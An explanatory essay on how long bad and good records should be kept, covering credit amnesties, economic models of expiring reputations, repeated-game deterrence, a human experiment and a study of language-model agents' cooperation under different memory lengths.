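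South Korea, for example, has repeatedly deleted overdue records. The Financial Services Commission's *Credit Recovery Support Available from Today for Up to 3.7 Million Individuals* (2025) announced a "one-off" deletion, although the country had run similar programmes in 2021 and 2024. The 2025 programme covered debts of up to 50 million won (about $35,000) that people had fallen behind on since January 2020, provided they repaid in full by the end of 2025. About 2.57 million people and business owners had already repaid, and another 1.12 million could still qualify.

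*The Disillusionment of Diligent Debtors*, an opinion column in Asia Business Daily, traces Korean amnesties back to 1999 and argues that they teach people to wait for the next one. Its most striking evidence is that 1.17 million people had supposedly benefited twice within about a year. But the column seems to have got this figure backwards, because the regulator's announcement gives almost exactly that total (773,000 individuals and 399,000 business owners) for people whom the earlier programmes had excluded.

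South Africa ordered its credit bureaus to remove bad records in April 2014, after an amnesty in 2007. Mail & Guardian's *Two million South Africans still fail to stay out of debt* (2015) reports that before the removal, three million people had accounts that lenders had written off, passed to collectors or treated similarly. The count fell to zero, then rose to 2.01 million by the end of the year. In a sample of 6,000 people who had benefited from the 2007 amnesty, 64 percent took on more credit, and 74 percent of those ended up with bad accounts.

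Like the rebound in Chile, these numbers come without a comparison group, so they are weaker evidence against amnesties than they look. The 2014 amnesty didn't cancel the debts, so some of the new entries may be for old bills that people still hadn't paid. The earlier relapses also overlapped with the 2008 financial crisis, and Davies, then the responsible minister, said in *Removal of adverse credit information and information on paid-up judgments* that people had returned to the lists for various reasons. The figures are evidence that an amnesty doesn't cure people's debt problems. To find out whether it led them to expect another, we would need to compare borrowers who had reason to expect one with similar borrowers who did not.

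The closest evidence on expectations concerns the forgiveness of American student loans. Turner (2026), in *Joe Biden's Student Debt Promises Lifted Delinquency by 7.5 Points*, reports a National Bureau of Economic Research study that links expected forgiveness to a rise of 7.5 percentage points in the share of borrowers at least 90 days behind by May 2025. This large effect makes it more credible that expecting leniency leads people to default. But a borrower who expects her default only to be hidden still owes the money, so she has much less to gain by not paying than one who expects the government to cancel her whole loan.

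How much a borrower gains depends on the terms. The South African amnesty removed bad records for people who still owed the money. The Korean and Chinese schemes require full repayment first, so a borrower who counts on the next one has a reason to pay late but little reason never to pay. Before China's scheme began, its central bank governor also tried to limit expectations by saying that each person could reset their credit standing only once, according to Yicai Global's *China to Offer One-Off Personal Credit Reset for Small Post-Covid Defaults*. Elul and Gottardi consider a similar bargain, in which a lender agrees not to report a default if the borrower later repays in full. This would keep the borrower in the pool with safe borrowers, but it works only for people who recover enough to pay, and owing part of their future income could reduce their effort in the meantime.

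## Should bad records be kept longer than good ones?

Elul and Gottardi would erase some failures and keep every success. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo (2024), in *Memory and Markets*, recommend nearly the reverse for markets where the average seller isn't worth buying from. There, they would keep bad records for a long but limited time and delete good ones quickly, or never show them.

*Memory and Markets* also gives a different reason for records to expire. In its model people change, so an old record gradually stops describing the person it is about, whereas Elul and Gottardi's borrowers stay safe or risky for life.

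### A record of someone who may have changed

At any moment a seller in the model is either good or bad. Now and then something resets her quality, such as new management at a company, a change in a borrower's circumstances or an update to an AI agent. After a reset she is good with probability μ, the share of good sellers in the whole population, whatever she was before. Resets arrive at an average rate of φ a year. If buyers think she is good with probability π and learn nothing new about her, their belief changes like this:

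dπ/dt = φ(μ − π)

Until the seller makes a sale, the belief π therefore moves towards the population average μ, quickly at first and then more slowly. When she makes a sale, the buyer discovers her quality and reports it honestly, which moves π to 1 if she is good and 0 if she is bad. Only the latest report about her matters, because it establishes her quality on that day. If that report was bad and is t years old, π = μ(1 − e^(−φt)).

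Suppose there are 100 sellers, and 40 percent of them are good at any time. A good product is worth $2 to a buyer, a bad one is worth nothing, and either costs the seller $1. Quality resets once every five years on average (φ = 0.2), and each seller gets about one chance a year to sell. Buyers compete, so the price equals what they expect the product to be worth. A seller won't accept less than $1, so she can sell only if buyers believe she is at least 50 percent likely to be good. Buyers would offer the average seller only 80 cents.

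### One permanent bad mark

If records last forever, buyers put a seller's chance of being good at zero just after a bad report, 25 percent after five years, 35 percent after ten and 39 percent after twenty. It never reaches 40 percent, and she needs 50 percent to sell. Without sales, she can't earn the good report that would clear her name, even if she has been good for years.

Every good seller eventually turns bad, makes one more sale and gets the mark. Even if buyers start out knowing which 40 sellers are good, only about 15 are still trading after ten years and about five after twenty. About 40 of the hundred are good throughout that time, but most of them end up shut out. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo prove that the share of sellers who trade falls to zero in the long run whenever the average seller is worth less than her cost.

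Trade in this market ends because buyers stop producing new information while the old information goes out of date. This happens even though nobody cheats or gets careless and every report is true.

### Letting the mark expire

Now suppose the bureau removes each bad mark after a fixed period and shows no good reports. Sellers with a visible mark can't sell, and the other sellers all look the same to buyers. The table gives the long-run result for different retention periods. The last column is what the products sold in a year are worth to buyers, minus what they cost to supply.

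| Bad mark visible for | Sellers able to trade | Share of them who are good | Gain from trade per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0 | – | $0 |
| 1 year | 69 | 56% | $8.30 |
| 2 years | 58 | 64% | $16.10 |
| 5 years | 43 | 74% | $20.20 |
| 10 years | 31 | 78% | $17.50 |
| 20 years | 20 | 80% | $11.80 |
| Forever | 0 | – | $0 |

With a six-month mark, bad sellers come back before most of them have had time to change. Unmarked products would then be worth 99 cents on average, just too little for anyone to sell. A twenty-year mark has the opposite problem. The sellers still trading are a little better than under a five-year mark, but at any time the rule keeps out 24 of the 40 good sellers, compared with about eight under the five-year rule. The best period in this example is about 4.8 years. (The numbers are invented, so this is no guide to what a credit law should say.)

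A retention rule can make trade possible only if reports stay useful for long enough. Reports go out of date when quality resets, and in the example no retention period works if that happens more than twice a year. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo also consider buyers who don't always leave feedback. Their formula implies that more than one buyer in ten must leave feedback for trade to occur in the example.

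### Why good records get in the way

A good report helps the seller who has it, but it takes her out of the group without a record and makes that group look worse. Suppose bad marks in the example last five years. If good reports stay visible for one year, 55 percent of the sellers without a record are good, which is above the 50 percent minimum that buyers need. The share falls to 50 percent at about 15 months and to 40 percent at two years, when no buyer would deal with anyone who lacked a record.

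Good sellers then suffer too, because one who happens to go two years without a sale loses her good report and joins the group nobody buys from, which she can't leave. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo call this group a possible "black hole" for the market. They prove that when what the average seller offers is worth less than it costs her to supply, trade can last only if good records expire sooner than bad ones.

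Good records also do more damage per year than bad records do good, because each new sale renews them. If quality almost never changed, a five-year bad mark would keep a bad seller out of the unrecorded group for five years. A five-year good mark would keep a good seller out until she went five years without a sale, which would take about 147 years at an average of one sale a year.

In their 2021 draft, Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo therefore worry that collecting more positive information in high-risk lending, as credit bureaus increasingly do, may shut out borrowers who have no record. They suggest that the rules in France and New Zealand may be safer than those in Australia or the United States. They also think eBay should at least have considered separate periods for praise and complaints in 2008, when it began basing its main seller rating on the past year's feedback alone. A right to have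 old search results removed on request has a related flaw, because people will ask to hide only what is bad about them.

The advice on good records warrants the most caution. In the model, a good report only raises the seller's price. She would have sold the same product without it, so society loses nothing when the bureau deletes it. But a real borrower with a good history may get a larger loan, and that prospect gives her a reason to repay.

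A platform could get the same result without deleting reports by keeping them all private and showing buyers only whether it recommends a seller. If it recommended every seller with at least a 25 percent chance of being good, the same sales would take place as with a five-year bad mark. The platform could then keep learning from good reports without those reports driving buyers away from other sellers.

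### What a second try is worth, and to whom

It seems strange to base a recommendation on a 25 percent chance. When a seller's bad mark expires after five years, her product is worth about 51 cents on average but costs $1 to supply. The sale therefore loses about 49 cents on average, and a buyer who knew her history would refuse it.

The sale also produces a new report, though. Three times in four the report is bad, and the seller waits another five years. One time in four it is good, and she then makes nine more good sales on average before her next bad one. Each good sale adds $1. The buyer who took the risk gets only the product. Other people use the report, and in this model competition between buyers passes most of the later gain to the seller through higher prices. So no buyer has a reason to pay for this test of the seller, even when it is well worth making.

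Expiry gets around this by hiding which sellers have an old mark. A buyer pays $1.47 for a product from any seller without a record and breaks even on average, because 74 percent of these sellers are good. The other unmarked sellers bear the cost, since their products would sell for more if the returning sellers stayed out. The best time for a mark to expire is when the expected loss on the seller's next sale equals the value of what buyers will learn from it. In the example, that happens when the seller's chance of being good reaches 24.8 percent.

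A good seller might instead pay for her own test by selling at a loss. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo allow for this in an extension where sellers are patient and know their own quality. Buyers offer nothing to anyone who tries to sell with a visible bad mark, because they suspect her, but a good seller might give her product away to earn a good report. The longer the mark lasts, the more this is worth to her. In the example, sellers wait for their marks to expire only if marks last no longer than about three and a half years. A borrower usually can't do the same as the good seller, because she needs the loan to start her project.

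Such a system also needs an operator with a reason to run it. Competing lenders have no reason to, but in Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's model, a monopoly platform that charges sellers a fee on each sale has one. It can collect the whole gain from trade through its fees, including the gain from later sales, so it chooses the cutoff that is best for society. That is a lot to expect of a monopoly, and the result also assumes that the platform can commit to the policy in advance.

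### Why the two models disagree

If the bureau in the example followed Elul and Gottardi's advice, erasing every bad report at once and keeping every good one forever, the sellers without a record would be worse than average. Nobody would buy from them, and the market would collapse. In Elul and Gottardi's model, the opposite rule, keeping bad reports and erasing good ones, would shut out entrepreneurs who would have used a second chance well and take away the lower interest rate that entrepreneurs earn by succeeding.

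Much depends on whether a stranger is worth dealing with. Elul and Gottardi's case for forgetting relies on lenders being able to break even on people with clean files. In the 40 percent example buyers can't, so trade depends on bad records to keep enough bad sellers out. If 60 percent of the sellers were good, trade would continue without any records, and the best period for a bad mark would fall from 4.8 years to about 3.3. Ordinary consumer lending is probably closer to this second case, so the warning about good records would apply only to riskier parts of the credit market.

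In Elul and Gottardi's model, entrepreneurs can fail through bad luck, but in *Memory and Markets* a good seller never gets a bad report. That second assumption favours keeping bad records for a long time, and it would be a poor one wherever accidents or false reports are common.

The basic version of *Memory and Markets* leaves out effort, but the 2021 draft adds it by letting sellers pay to improve their chances at the next reset. The main results still hold if the cost of effort is low enough. That threshold depends on the retention period, because a seller with a fresh mark gains little from becoming good if she can't sell for years. In the example, keeping the mark for ten years instead of five cuts the highest cost she would accept by more than half.

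They differ most sharply over people who don't respond to incentives at all. Elul and Gottardi would keep these people's failures on file permanently, but Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo consider a permanent record the worst choice even then, because the person may no longer be the same risk. Changes in a person's risk are therefore a reason to let records expire even if a fresh start makes no one behave better. The German and American credit evidence fits this reasonably well, since the extra risk after a default shrinks with time, though some remains when a bankruptcy flag expires.

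### Building a good name in order to spend it

A seller in *Memory and Markets* can't choose when she turns bad, but a party that can may time its bad behavior around the date its record expires. Liu and Skrzypacz (2014), in *Limited records and reputation bubbles*, study a firm that serves one customer after another, each of whom sees only its last few dealings. The firm is either honest and always delivers the same quality, or opportunistic and would rather deliver nothing. Customers can't tell from a clean record which kind of firm they are dealing with.

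*Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) describes what the opportunist does when customers can see the last K dealings. Once all K are good, it cheats the next customer. It then sometimes delivers quality and sometimes cheats until it has K good dealings in a row, when it cheats again.

In the simplest case, each customer sees one past dealing. She can buy a customised product, which is worth it only if the firm is at least 50 percent likely to make an effort, or a safer standard one. After a good dealing, she buys the customised product, and an opportunist cheats her. After a bad dealing, everyone knows the firm is an opportunist, and it makes an effort half the time. Overall, an opportunist makes an effort in only one dealing out of three. Customers understand this but still trust a firm after a single good dealing, because in this example at least half of all firms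 are honest and one past dealing is too little evidence to judge by.

With a longer window, customers who can still see the firm's last offence know what kind of firm it is. They still trust it a little more after each good dealing, because it is getting closer to a clean record and has more to lose by cheating. Liu and Skrzypacz call this a reputation bubble. The informed customers benefit at the expense of later ones who see only the clean record.

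This cycle is more dangerous for some registers than others. A person who goes bankrupt to exploit lenders must wait seven or ten years to do it again, but an online seller who can complete K small sales in a week can clear a bad record in that week. When parties deal that often, a window that counts dealings offers little protection unless it is long or gives large dealings more weight.

The effective window may also be shorter than the official one. *Information Acquisition and Reputation Dynamics* (Liu, 2011) models customers who have to pay to look into a firm's past. An opportunistic firm behaves well until its last offence is too old for any customer to find, then exploits the customers who trust it most. eBay's 2008 change created a similar situation, since older feedback stayed available but took some effort to find.

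A longer window makes the opportunist behave well for longer before it can cheat a fully trusting customer. The window can be finite. Mailath and Samuelson report that once K passes a certain length, a very patient firm does about as well as if it could promise quality and be believed. Lengthening the window may have a drawback, however. Kaya and Roy (2020), in *Market Screening with Limited Records*, find that a longer record lets the market retest a seller less often, but also changes how much a bad seller gains by imitating a good one.

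Records that fade gradually can do less to encourage good behavior than records kept for a fixed period. *Essays on reputation and repeated games* models customers who see a random sample of a firm's past dealings, with older dealings less likely to appear. If that likelihood falls with age faster than a fairly lax threshold, the firm always does whatever earns it the most today.

All of these rules assume that a firm can't delete its own record. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023) drops that assumption and finds that even a very small share of opportunists who can erase their records makes a good reputation nearly worthless. An honest firm can then prove itself only by the length of its good record, which takes so long to build that, over a long life, the firm earns little more than it would if nobody ever trusted it. In such a market, deleting good records early, as Kovbasyuk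 and Spagnolo advise, would remove the only evidence customers have of a firm's honesty.

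## How long must an offence be remembered to deter the next one?

A record deters an offence if the offender loses more from the resulting punishment than it gains from the offence. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs, two rounds of memory can be enough. A much longer memory mostly increases the damage from mistakes.

### The shortest record that deters

Suppose two players have been cooperating and earning 3 points each per round. If either cheats, both defect for as long as the offence stays visible, then go back to cooperating. Defections during the punishment don't count as new offences. The discount factor, β, is 0.9, so a point in the next round is worth 0.9 points now, and a point two rounds away is worth 0.81.

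Cheating brings 5 points instead of 3, a gain of 2. In each round of punishment, the cheat earns 1 point instead of 3, a loss of 2. If the offence is visible for one round, that loss is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points today, so cheating pays. A second round adds 0.81 × 2 = 1.62, which raises the cost to 3.42, and cheating no longer pays. A record that lasts K rounds deters if

T − R ≤ (R − P)(β + β² + … + βᴷ)

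Each extra round of punishment adds less to the cheat's loss than the one before. The cheat loses 11.7 points from ten rounds of punishment, and only 18 from a permanent record.

The two-round minimum depends on these numbers. With a discount factor of 0.6, the record has to last three rounds, and below 0.5 even a permanent record does not deter cheating. If the register catches only half of all offences, the minimum is again three rounds, and if it catches fewer than one in nine, no record is long enough. An unusual deal in which cheating gains 10 points requires a record of eight rounds. A single retention period for every kind of offence will therefore be too long for some and too short for others.

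### What mistakes do to a long record

Now suppose the register wrongly shows that one player cheated in 2 percent of the rounds in which both cooperate. A false entry then appears after 50 cooperative rounds on average, and K rounds of punishment follow. In the long run, the pair spends K ÷ (K + 50) of its rounds in punishment.

| Offence visible for | Cost of cheating | Share of rounds in punishment | Average points per round |
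|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 1.73 | Too weak to deter | 1.00 |
| 2 rounds | 3.24 | 4% | 2.92 |
| 5 rounds | 6.73 | 9% | 2.82 |
| 10 rounds | 10.28 | 17% | 2.67 |
| 50 rounds | 14.88 | 50% | 2.00 |
| Forever | 14.95 | 100% eventually | 1.00 eventually |

Mistakes weaken deterrence a little, because a player who cooperates may be punished anyway and the cooperation that a cheat gives up is worth slightly less. But a cheat still loses 3.24 points over two rounds of punishment, more than the 2 gained by cheating. Going from ten rounds to fifty increases the cheat's loss by less than 50%, but triples the time that two honest players spend punishing each other for nothing.

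These figures assume that the register catches all real cheating and that false entries appear only in cooperative rounds. If false entries could also appear during a punishment and restart it, the pair would spend 64 percent of the time in punishment under the fifty-round record. The figures also assume that the relationship never ends. If 0.9 were instead the chance that the two players meet again, they would have ten rounds together on average, and only about one pair in six would ever get a false entry. A permanent record does less harm in short relationships, unless the next partner can see the entry in a shared register.

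### When retaliation goes on the record

So far, the register has distinguished punishment from cheating. If it instead counts every defection as an offence, a single false entry is enough to cause grudge lock-in, even when records last only two rounds, just as one accident was enough among the tit-for-tat players.

In a large group, the feud also spreads. Suppose each defection stays visible for two rounds, everyone meets a new partner each round, and the rule is to defect against anyone with a visible mark. A clerical error gives Ann a false mark. Even if she keeps cooperating, the two people who punish her each get a mark, and so do the people who punish them. The number of new marks each round grows as 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. After ten rounds, 144 people have a visible mark, provided the group is large enough that marked people rarely meet each other.

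*Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) calculates how many players have clean records once such a process settles. In its model, newcomers with clean records constantly replace players who leave, and a record is a count of past defections. Suppose players stay for five rounds on average and the register records 2 percent of cooperative moves as defections. If everyone defects against anybody with a recorded defection, only 25 percent of players have a clean record at any time. If the register ignored defections against players who already had a mark, about 93 percent would. Most of the marked records therefore result from counting retaliation as an offence, although reporting errors start the retaliation.

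Tolerating one recorded defection helps a great deal. Under a two-strike rule, a population settles at 98.6 percent cooperators if it starts with clean records, but at 65 percent if it starts with bad ones. An early run of bad luck can therefore have permanent effects.

### Why people stop punishing

Counting retaliation as an offence also removes the reason to retaliate. With the payoffs used here, a player gains 2 points by cheating someone who cooperates, but only 1 by defecting against someone who defects (1 point instead of 0). A register that records defections without the partner's behaviour damages her reputation equally in both cases. If she loses more than 2 points from that damage, she won't cheat, but she won't punish cheats either. If she loses less than 1, she will do both. If she loses between 1 and 2, she will cheat honest partners and cooperate with dishonest ones, which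 is the opposite of what deterrence requires.

*Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2021) examines strict equilibria, which are stable patterns of play in which every player would lose by doing anything else. It proves that if records show only a player's own acts, and a player gains at least as much from cheating a cooperator as from defecting against a defector, then the only strict equilibrium is that everyone always defects, however long the records are kept. The result also covers simple exchanges of gifts, where withholding a gift saves the same amount whatever the other person does.

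A bare record of acts can work if cheating is less tempting. Suppose the payoff for cheating a cooperator is 3.5 instead of 5. Cheating then gains 0.5 points and punishing still gains 1, so reputational damage worth 0.8 points would deter cheating but not punishment. In games like this, Clark and colleagues find that nearly everyone can cooperate if players live long and errors are rare. This result assumes that players can't tamper with their files. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024) reaches a contrasting conclusion for players who can erase entries.

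### Recording what the other side did

The remedy is to record some of the context. In their 2021 paper, Clark and colleagues add the partner's move in the same round to each entry, so that defection counts as an offence only if the partner cooperated. This makes nearly full cooperation possible in any prisoner's dilemma, again provided that players are long-lived and errors are rare.

One of their schemes lets offenders regain good standing. Players start in good standing and cooperate with others in good standing. An offender goes into bad standing, and she and anyone she meets both defect. After M rounds of mutual defection she returns to good standing. M has to be large enough to deter offences and small enough that most players are in good standing at any time. With the payoffs and discount factor used above, two rounds would again be enough if errors are rare. Only rounds of mutual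 defection count towards M, so an offender can't regain good standing by avoiding everybody.

The partner's move only roughly indicates why a player acted as it did. It works here because the offender defects too, which makes the punisher's entry look justified. If Ann cooperated while taking her punishment, each punisher's entry would read "defected against a cooperator", like an unprovoked attack. To protect the punishers, the register would have to store part of Ann's history in their files, namely that she was in bad standing at the time. The scheme is also hard on victims, since a player who cooperates with a cheat goes into bad standing. A prisoner's dilemma doesn't need that part of the rule, because defecting against a defector already gives a higher payoff than cooperating.

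According to Clark and colleagues, eBay and Amazon Marketplace show users nothing about how a seller's past customers behaved, but Airbnb users can look up how their partner's past partners behaved.

Another solution is to punish by refusing to deal. A player gains nothing by walking away from an honest partner if cooperating would have left it better off, so a register can ignore refusals and still record every defection. Clark and colleagues show that adding this exit option makes cooperation possible even when records contain only a player's own acts. Banks already punish defaulters this way, by refusing to lend to them. Parties that can't avoid each other, such as neighbouring states, can't do this, so they need a register that shows who defected first.

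### When everyone can see the expiry date

A punishment that ends on a known date gives people a reason to stop enforcing it before then. Bhaskar and Thomas (2019), in *Community Enforcement of Trust with Bounded Memory*, study large groups whose members trust a different stranger each time and can see offences only for a limited period. Deterrence requires everyone to refuse to deal with offenders until that period is over. But an offender whose record is about to clear is a good person to deal with, because she will soon have a clean record to protect.

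In an invented loan market, a borrower who repays gains 2 points a round from being able to borrow, and defaulting brings her 2 more points immediately. The discount factor is 0.9, the register shows a default for three rounds, and lenders are supposed to refuse anyone with a visible default. If one lender broke that rule and lent to her while her default was still visible, she would weigh the 2 points from defaulting again against what she would lose by restarting the three rounds.

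| Her last default | Cost to her of defaulting again | Would she repay? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round ago | 1.46 | No |
| 2 rounds ago | 3.08 | Yes |
| 3 rounds ago | 4.88 | Yes |
| None on file | 4.88 | Yes |

A borrower who defaulted three rounds ago is exactly as safe as one with a clean file, because both will have a clean file next round if they repay and both face the full penalty if they don't. A lender who can see the date will lend to her and make a profit. The same is true of a borrower who defaulted two rounds ago. Once lenders lend to both, a default shuts a borrower out for only one round. She loses 1.8 points from this, less than the 2 she gains by defaulting, so even borrowers with clean files stop repaying and lending ends.

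A longer period doesn't solve the problem. In its last round a ten-round mark has the same flaw, so lenders treat it as a nine-round mark, which then has the same flaw in its own last round. Bhaskar and Thomas show that the exclusion unravels completely when the register gives full details of recent history. (Their result covers equilibria that survive small private differences in people's payoffs.)

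Hiding the date of a default can restore the punishment. Suppose the register shows only that a default happened at some point in the last three rounds, and that accidental defaults arrive at a steady rate. A lender then faces a pool of borrowers in which one in three would default again. If a repaid loan earns the lender 1 point and a default costs 5, lending to this pool loses 1 point per loan on average. Lenders therefore refuse everyone in it, the exclusion lasts its full three rounds, and borrowers with clean files have good reason to repay. Bhaskar and Thomas describe this as adverse selection created by the coarse record. Adverse selection usually harms a market, but here it makes the punishment credible.

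The vagueness that supports deterrence also makes redemption harder, as it did with the Swedish credit flag, because someone in the last month of her retention period looks no better than someone in the first.

American credit files show the dates of old defaults, yet the credit market hasn't unravelled, probably because lenders also learn something about a borrower from a default. As Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo point out, moral hazard is the only problem in Bhaskar and Thomas's model, so an old offence there is no evidence of lasting bad character. The model's result applies best where the parties are much alike and only the threat of exclusion keeps them honest.

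### A longer window can make partners more lenient

Pei (2022), in *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, finds another way a longer record can weaken punishment. Customers see how often a seller cheated in the last K dealings but not in what order. Suppose a customer will deal as long as the risk of being cheated is below 20 percent, and the record covers the last ten dealings. A seller can then cheat once in every ten dealings indefinitely. A customer who sees the one offence knows he is dishonest, but she puts the risk of being cheated this time at only about 10 percent and deals with him anyway.

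In Pei's model, a longer window of visible dealings lets more customers see an offence but gives each of them less reason to act on it. With a window of three dealings, one visible offence suggests a risk of about a third, so a customer stays away. Customers are sure to do nearly as well as possible only if the window is shorter than a cutoff that depends on the payoffs. This result requires that a seller gives up relatively less by making an honest effort when customers trust him, but it still runs against the usual assumption that a longer record protects customers better.

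### Victims who keep quiet

Many registers also depend on victims to report offences. Ali and Miller (2016), in *Ostracism and Forgiveness*, show that permanent exclusion can make victims prefer silence. In their example, Ann, Bob and Carol work in pairs, and each pair meets at random times. Greater effort helps the partner more but makes shirking more tempting. The third player can't see what a pair does, and players can hide past dealings but can't invent them.

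Suppose each pair meets about once a month and the players discount the future at 10 percent a month. The threat of losing one partner then sustains an effort level of 10. If everyone had to disclose everything, Ann would lose both partners by cheating one, and the pairs could sustain 20. If reports are voluntary but honest, the pairs can sustain about 13, because Ann might meet Carol before Bob does and cheat her too.

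But Bob won't report honestly. If he tells Carol what Ann did, they both shun Ann for good, and he and Carol can then sustain work at only 10, which is worth 110 points to him. If he says nothing, Carol still works at 13 and he can shirk on her, which is worth 188. With Ann excluded, Bob has less to lose by shirking, so he stops behaving well too. Ali and Miller prove that permanent exclusion therefore never does better than leaving each pair to police itself.

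Temporary exclusion can work better than permanent exclusion. Bob expects to work with Ann again, and cheating Carol would delay that because he would have to wait for forgiveness himself. The proof requires patient players or a large enough group. A permanent penalty may deprive the register of the reports it needs, which is a reason for expiry separate from compassion for the offender. The argument is much weaker where a bank's computer reports every missed payment automatically.

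### An experiment with limited memory

*Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested how the amount people can remember affects their cooperation. The researchers put 368 students at Beijing Normal University into 46 groups of eight to play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. In each of about 150 rounds, every student played against a random, anonymous member of their group, so any two students met roughly once every seven rounds.

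Students couldn't tell whom they were facing, so all they knew about a partner was what the screen showed them. This let the researchers control how much students could remember about a partner without measuring anyone's recall. Depending on the group, the screen showed either no past moves or both players' moves from their last one, two, three or four encounters with each other.

Students cooperated in about half their moves at the start. Cooperation fell to about 10 percent among those who could see no past encounters, but ended above 50 percent in every other group. It was highest, at about 60 percent, among students who could see two past encounters, significantly higher than among those who could see none or four. The paper doesn't report a significant difference between two encounters and either one or three, so it is safer to conclude that a limited memory works best than that two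 encounters is the ideal number.

Memory had two opposite effects. Students who saw a longer record of unbroken cooperation were less likely to defect. In Ma and colleagues' fitted model, that chance falls from 30 percent with one visible encounter to 9 percent with two and under 1 percent with four. But students also reacted more strongly to bad moves than to good ones, and a longer record kept the bad moves in view. After unbroken defection, students who saw only the last encounter were more likely to try cooperating again than those who saw two, three or four. Most pairs settled into steady cooperation or steady defection and rarely left either.

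The model matches the peak at two encounters, but this is weak confirmation, because the researchers chose its two free parameters to fit the cooperation rates it was meant to explain. There were also only about nine groups for each memory length. The experiment can't show how the best memory length changes with the number of errors, because the students made their own mistakes and betrayals, whereas the calculation above added false entries at a fixed rate.

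*The Memory Curse* cites these results as evidence that too long a memory makes people hold grudges, and reports a similar pattern in language-model agents. But four encounters is a short memory by most standards, and the students with that memory length still cooperated more than half the time by the end.

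## Do AI agents that remember more cooperate less?

Agents built on language models suit memory experiments because the experimenter controls what they remember. Before each move, an agent receives a prompt, a text that describes the situation and contains all the agent's information about earlier rounds. In *The Memory Curse*, the drop in cooperation with longer memory depended heavily on the game, and the contents of the record mattered more than its length.

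### Seven models and four games

The researchers used seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds. Depending on the run, each agent saw the moves and payoffs from the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds, wrote brief reasoning and then chose a move. In the prompt, the researchers told each agent that the chance of another round was 99 percent and asked it to maximise its total payoff over the long run.

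Each game tempts players away from the outcome that is best for the group:

- **Prisoner's dilemma:** Two players get 200 points each if both cooperate and 100 each if both defect. Cheating a cooperator brings 300 and leaves the victim with nothing.
- **Public goods game:** Three players each keep a point or put it in a pot, which grows by half before they share it equally. Everyone gets 1.5 points if all contribute, but each player would gain half a point by holding back.
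- **Traveler's dilemma:** Two players each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. If the claims differ, both get the lower one, and then the lower claimant gains 2 points and the higher claimant loses 2. Claiming 5 counts as cooperation.
- **Trust game:** One player decides whether to invest more money with the other, who decides at the same time whether to share the proceeds. Both get 10 points if they cooperate and 4 if neither does. Keeping the proceeds of a full investment brings 20 and leaves the investor with nothing.

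With no history, every model cooperated in less than 15 percent of its moves in the trust game, and every model except Mistral-7B stayed below 12 percent in the public goods game. This is expected, since an agent that can't see the past can't reward or punish anyone for it. A short memory usually raised cooperation a great deal. In the trust game, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in 3 percent of its moves with no memory and 93 percent when it could remember two rounds.

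Two rounds of memory should be enough to deter cheating in this prisoner's dilemma, according to the formula in the previous section. A player gains 100 points by cheating, but loses 99 points after one round of punishment and a total of 197 after two. A longer memory adds deterrence that the players don't need. The table shows how the percentage of cooperative moves changed when the history length rose from 2 rounds to 80.

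| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 100 → 100 | 74 → 53 | 70 → 35 | 51 → 10 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92 → 21 | 44 → 5 | 42 → 3 | 29 → 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 → 100 | 75 → 4 | 93 → 13 | 93 → 7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 51 → 7 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 100 → 100 | 83 → 46 | 99 → 100 | 45 → 2 |
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 85 | 75 → 50 | 25 → 17 | 38 → 35 |
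| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100 → 100 | 99 → 98 | 89 → 8 | 98 → 98 |

The researchers count 18 of these 28 combinations as declines and class the other ten as holding at 95 percent or more, though one of the ten, Qwen in the trust game, dipped to 90 percent at ten rounds. The declines range from collapses like GPT-OSS-20B's fall from 92.1 to 20.6 percent in the prisoner's dilemma to Mistral's loss of three points in the trust game.

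Five of the seven models cooperated in almost every round of the prisoner's dilemma, whether they saw one past round or eighty. Someone who tested only that game would have concluded that memory length hardly matters. Being large did not reliably keep a model cooperative, since GPT-OSS-120B cooperated perfectly in the prisoner's dilemma but hardly at all in the trust game.

The collapses look like self-sustaining cycles of retaliation. Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent occasionally defects for no good reason and its partner retaliates. With a long window, both moves stay in the prompt for many rounds and lead to more retaliation, so early luck can decide the whole game. In the traveler's dilemma with 40 visible rounds, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 34 percent of the time on average, but the spread across its three runs implies that the agents cooperated almost fully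 in one run and hardly at all in the other two. Each setting had only three runs, so averages like this are rough.

### Replacing the record

Long histories could reduce cooperation because models handle long prompts badly, or because of what the histories contain. To find out which, the researchers kept the trust game history at 80 rounds but replaced the older rounds with invented ones in which both players had cooperated. The table compares the results with those from ordinary short and long memories.

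| Model | 2 real rounds | 80 real rounds | 2 real and 78 invented rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51% | 10% | 84% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 29% | 3% | 36% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51% | 7% | 97% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45% | 2% | 88% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 35% | 45% |

The prompts in the last two columns are equally long, so the difference must come from their contents. A similar test in the traveler's dilemma supports this. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 42 percent of the time when it was shown two real rounds and an invented past of pure cooperation. It cooperated 3 percent of the time when the invented past also included mutual defections, in proportion to how the model actually played.

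In the comparison more useful for the question of expiry, all five models cooperated more when given two real rounds with a good past added than when given the same two rounds alone, and three cooperated much more. A short window removes the evidence of old defections, but also any evidence that the partner can be trusted. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's advice to delete good records early therefore looks doubtful for partners who deal with each other repeatedly, though the advice was about strangers.

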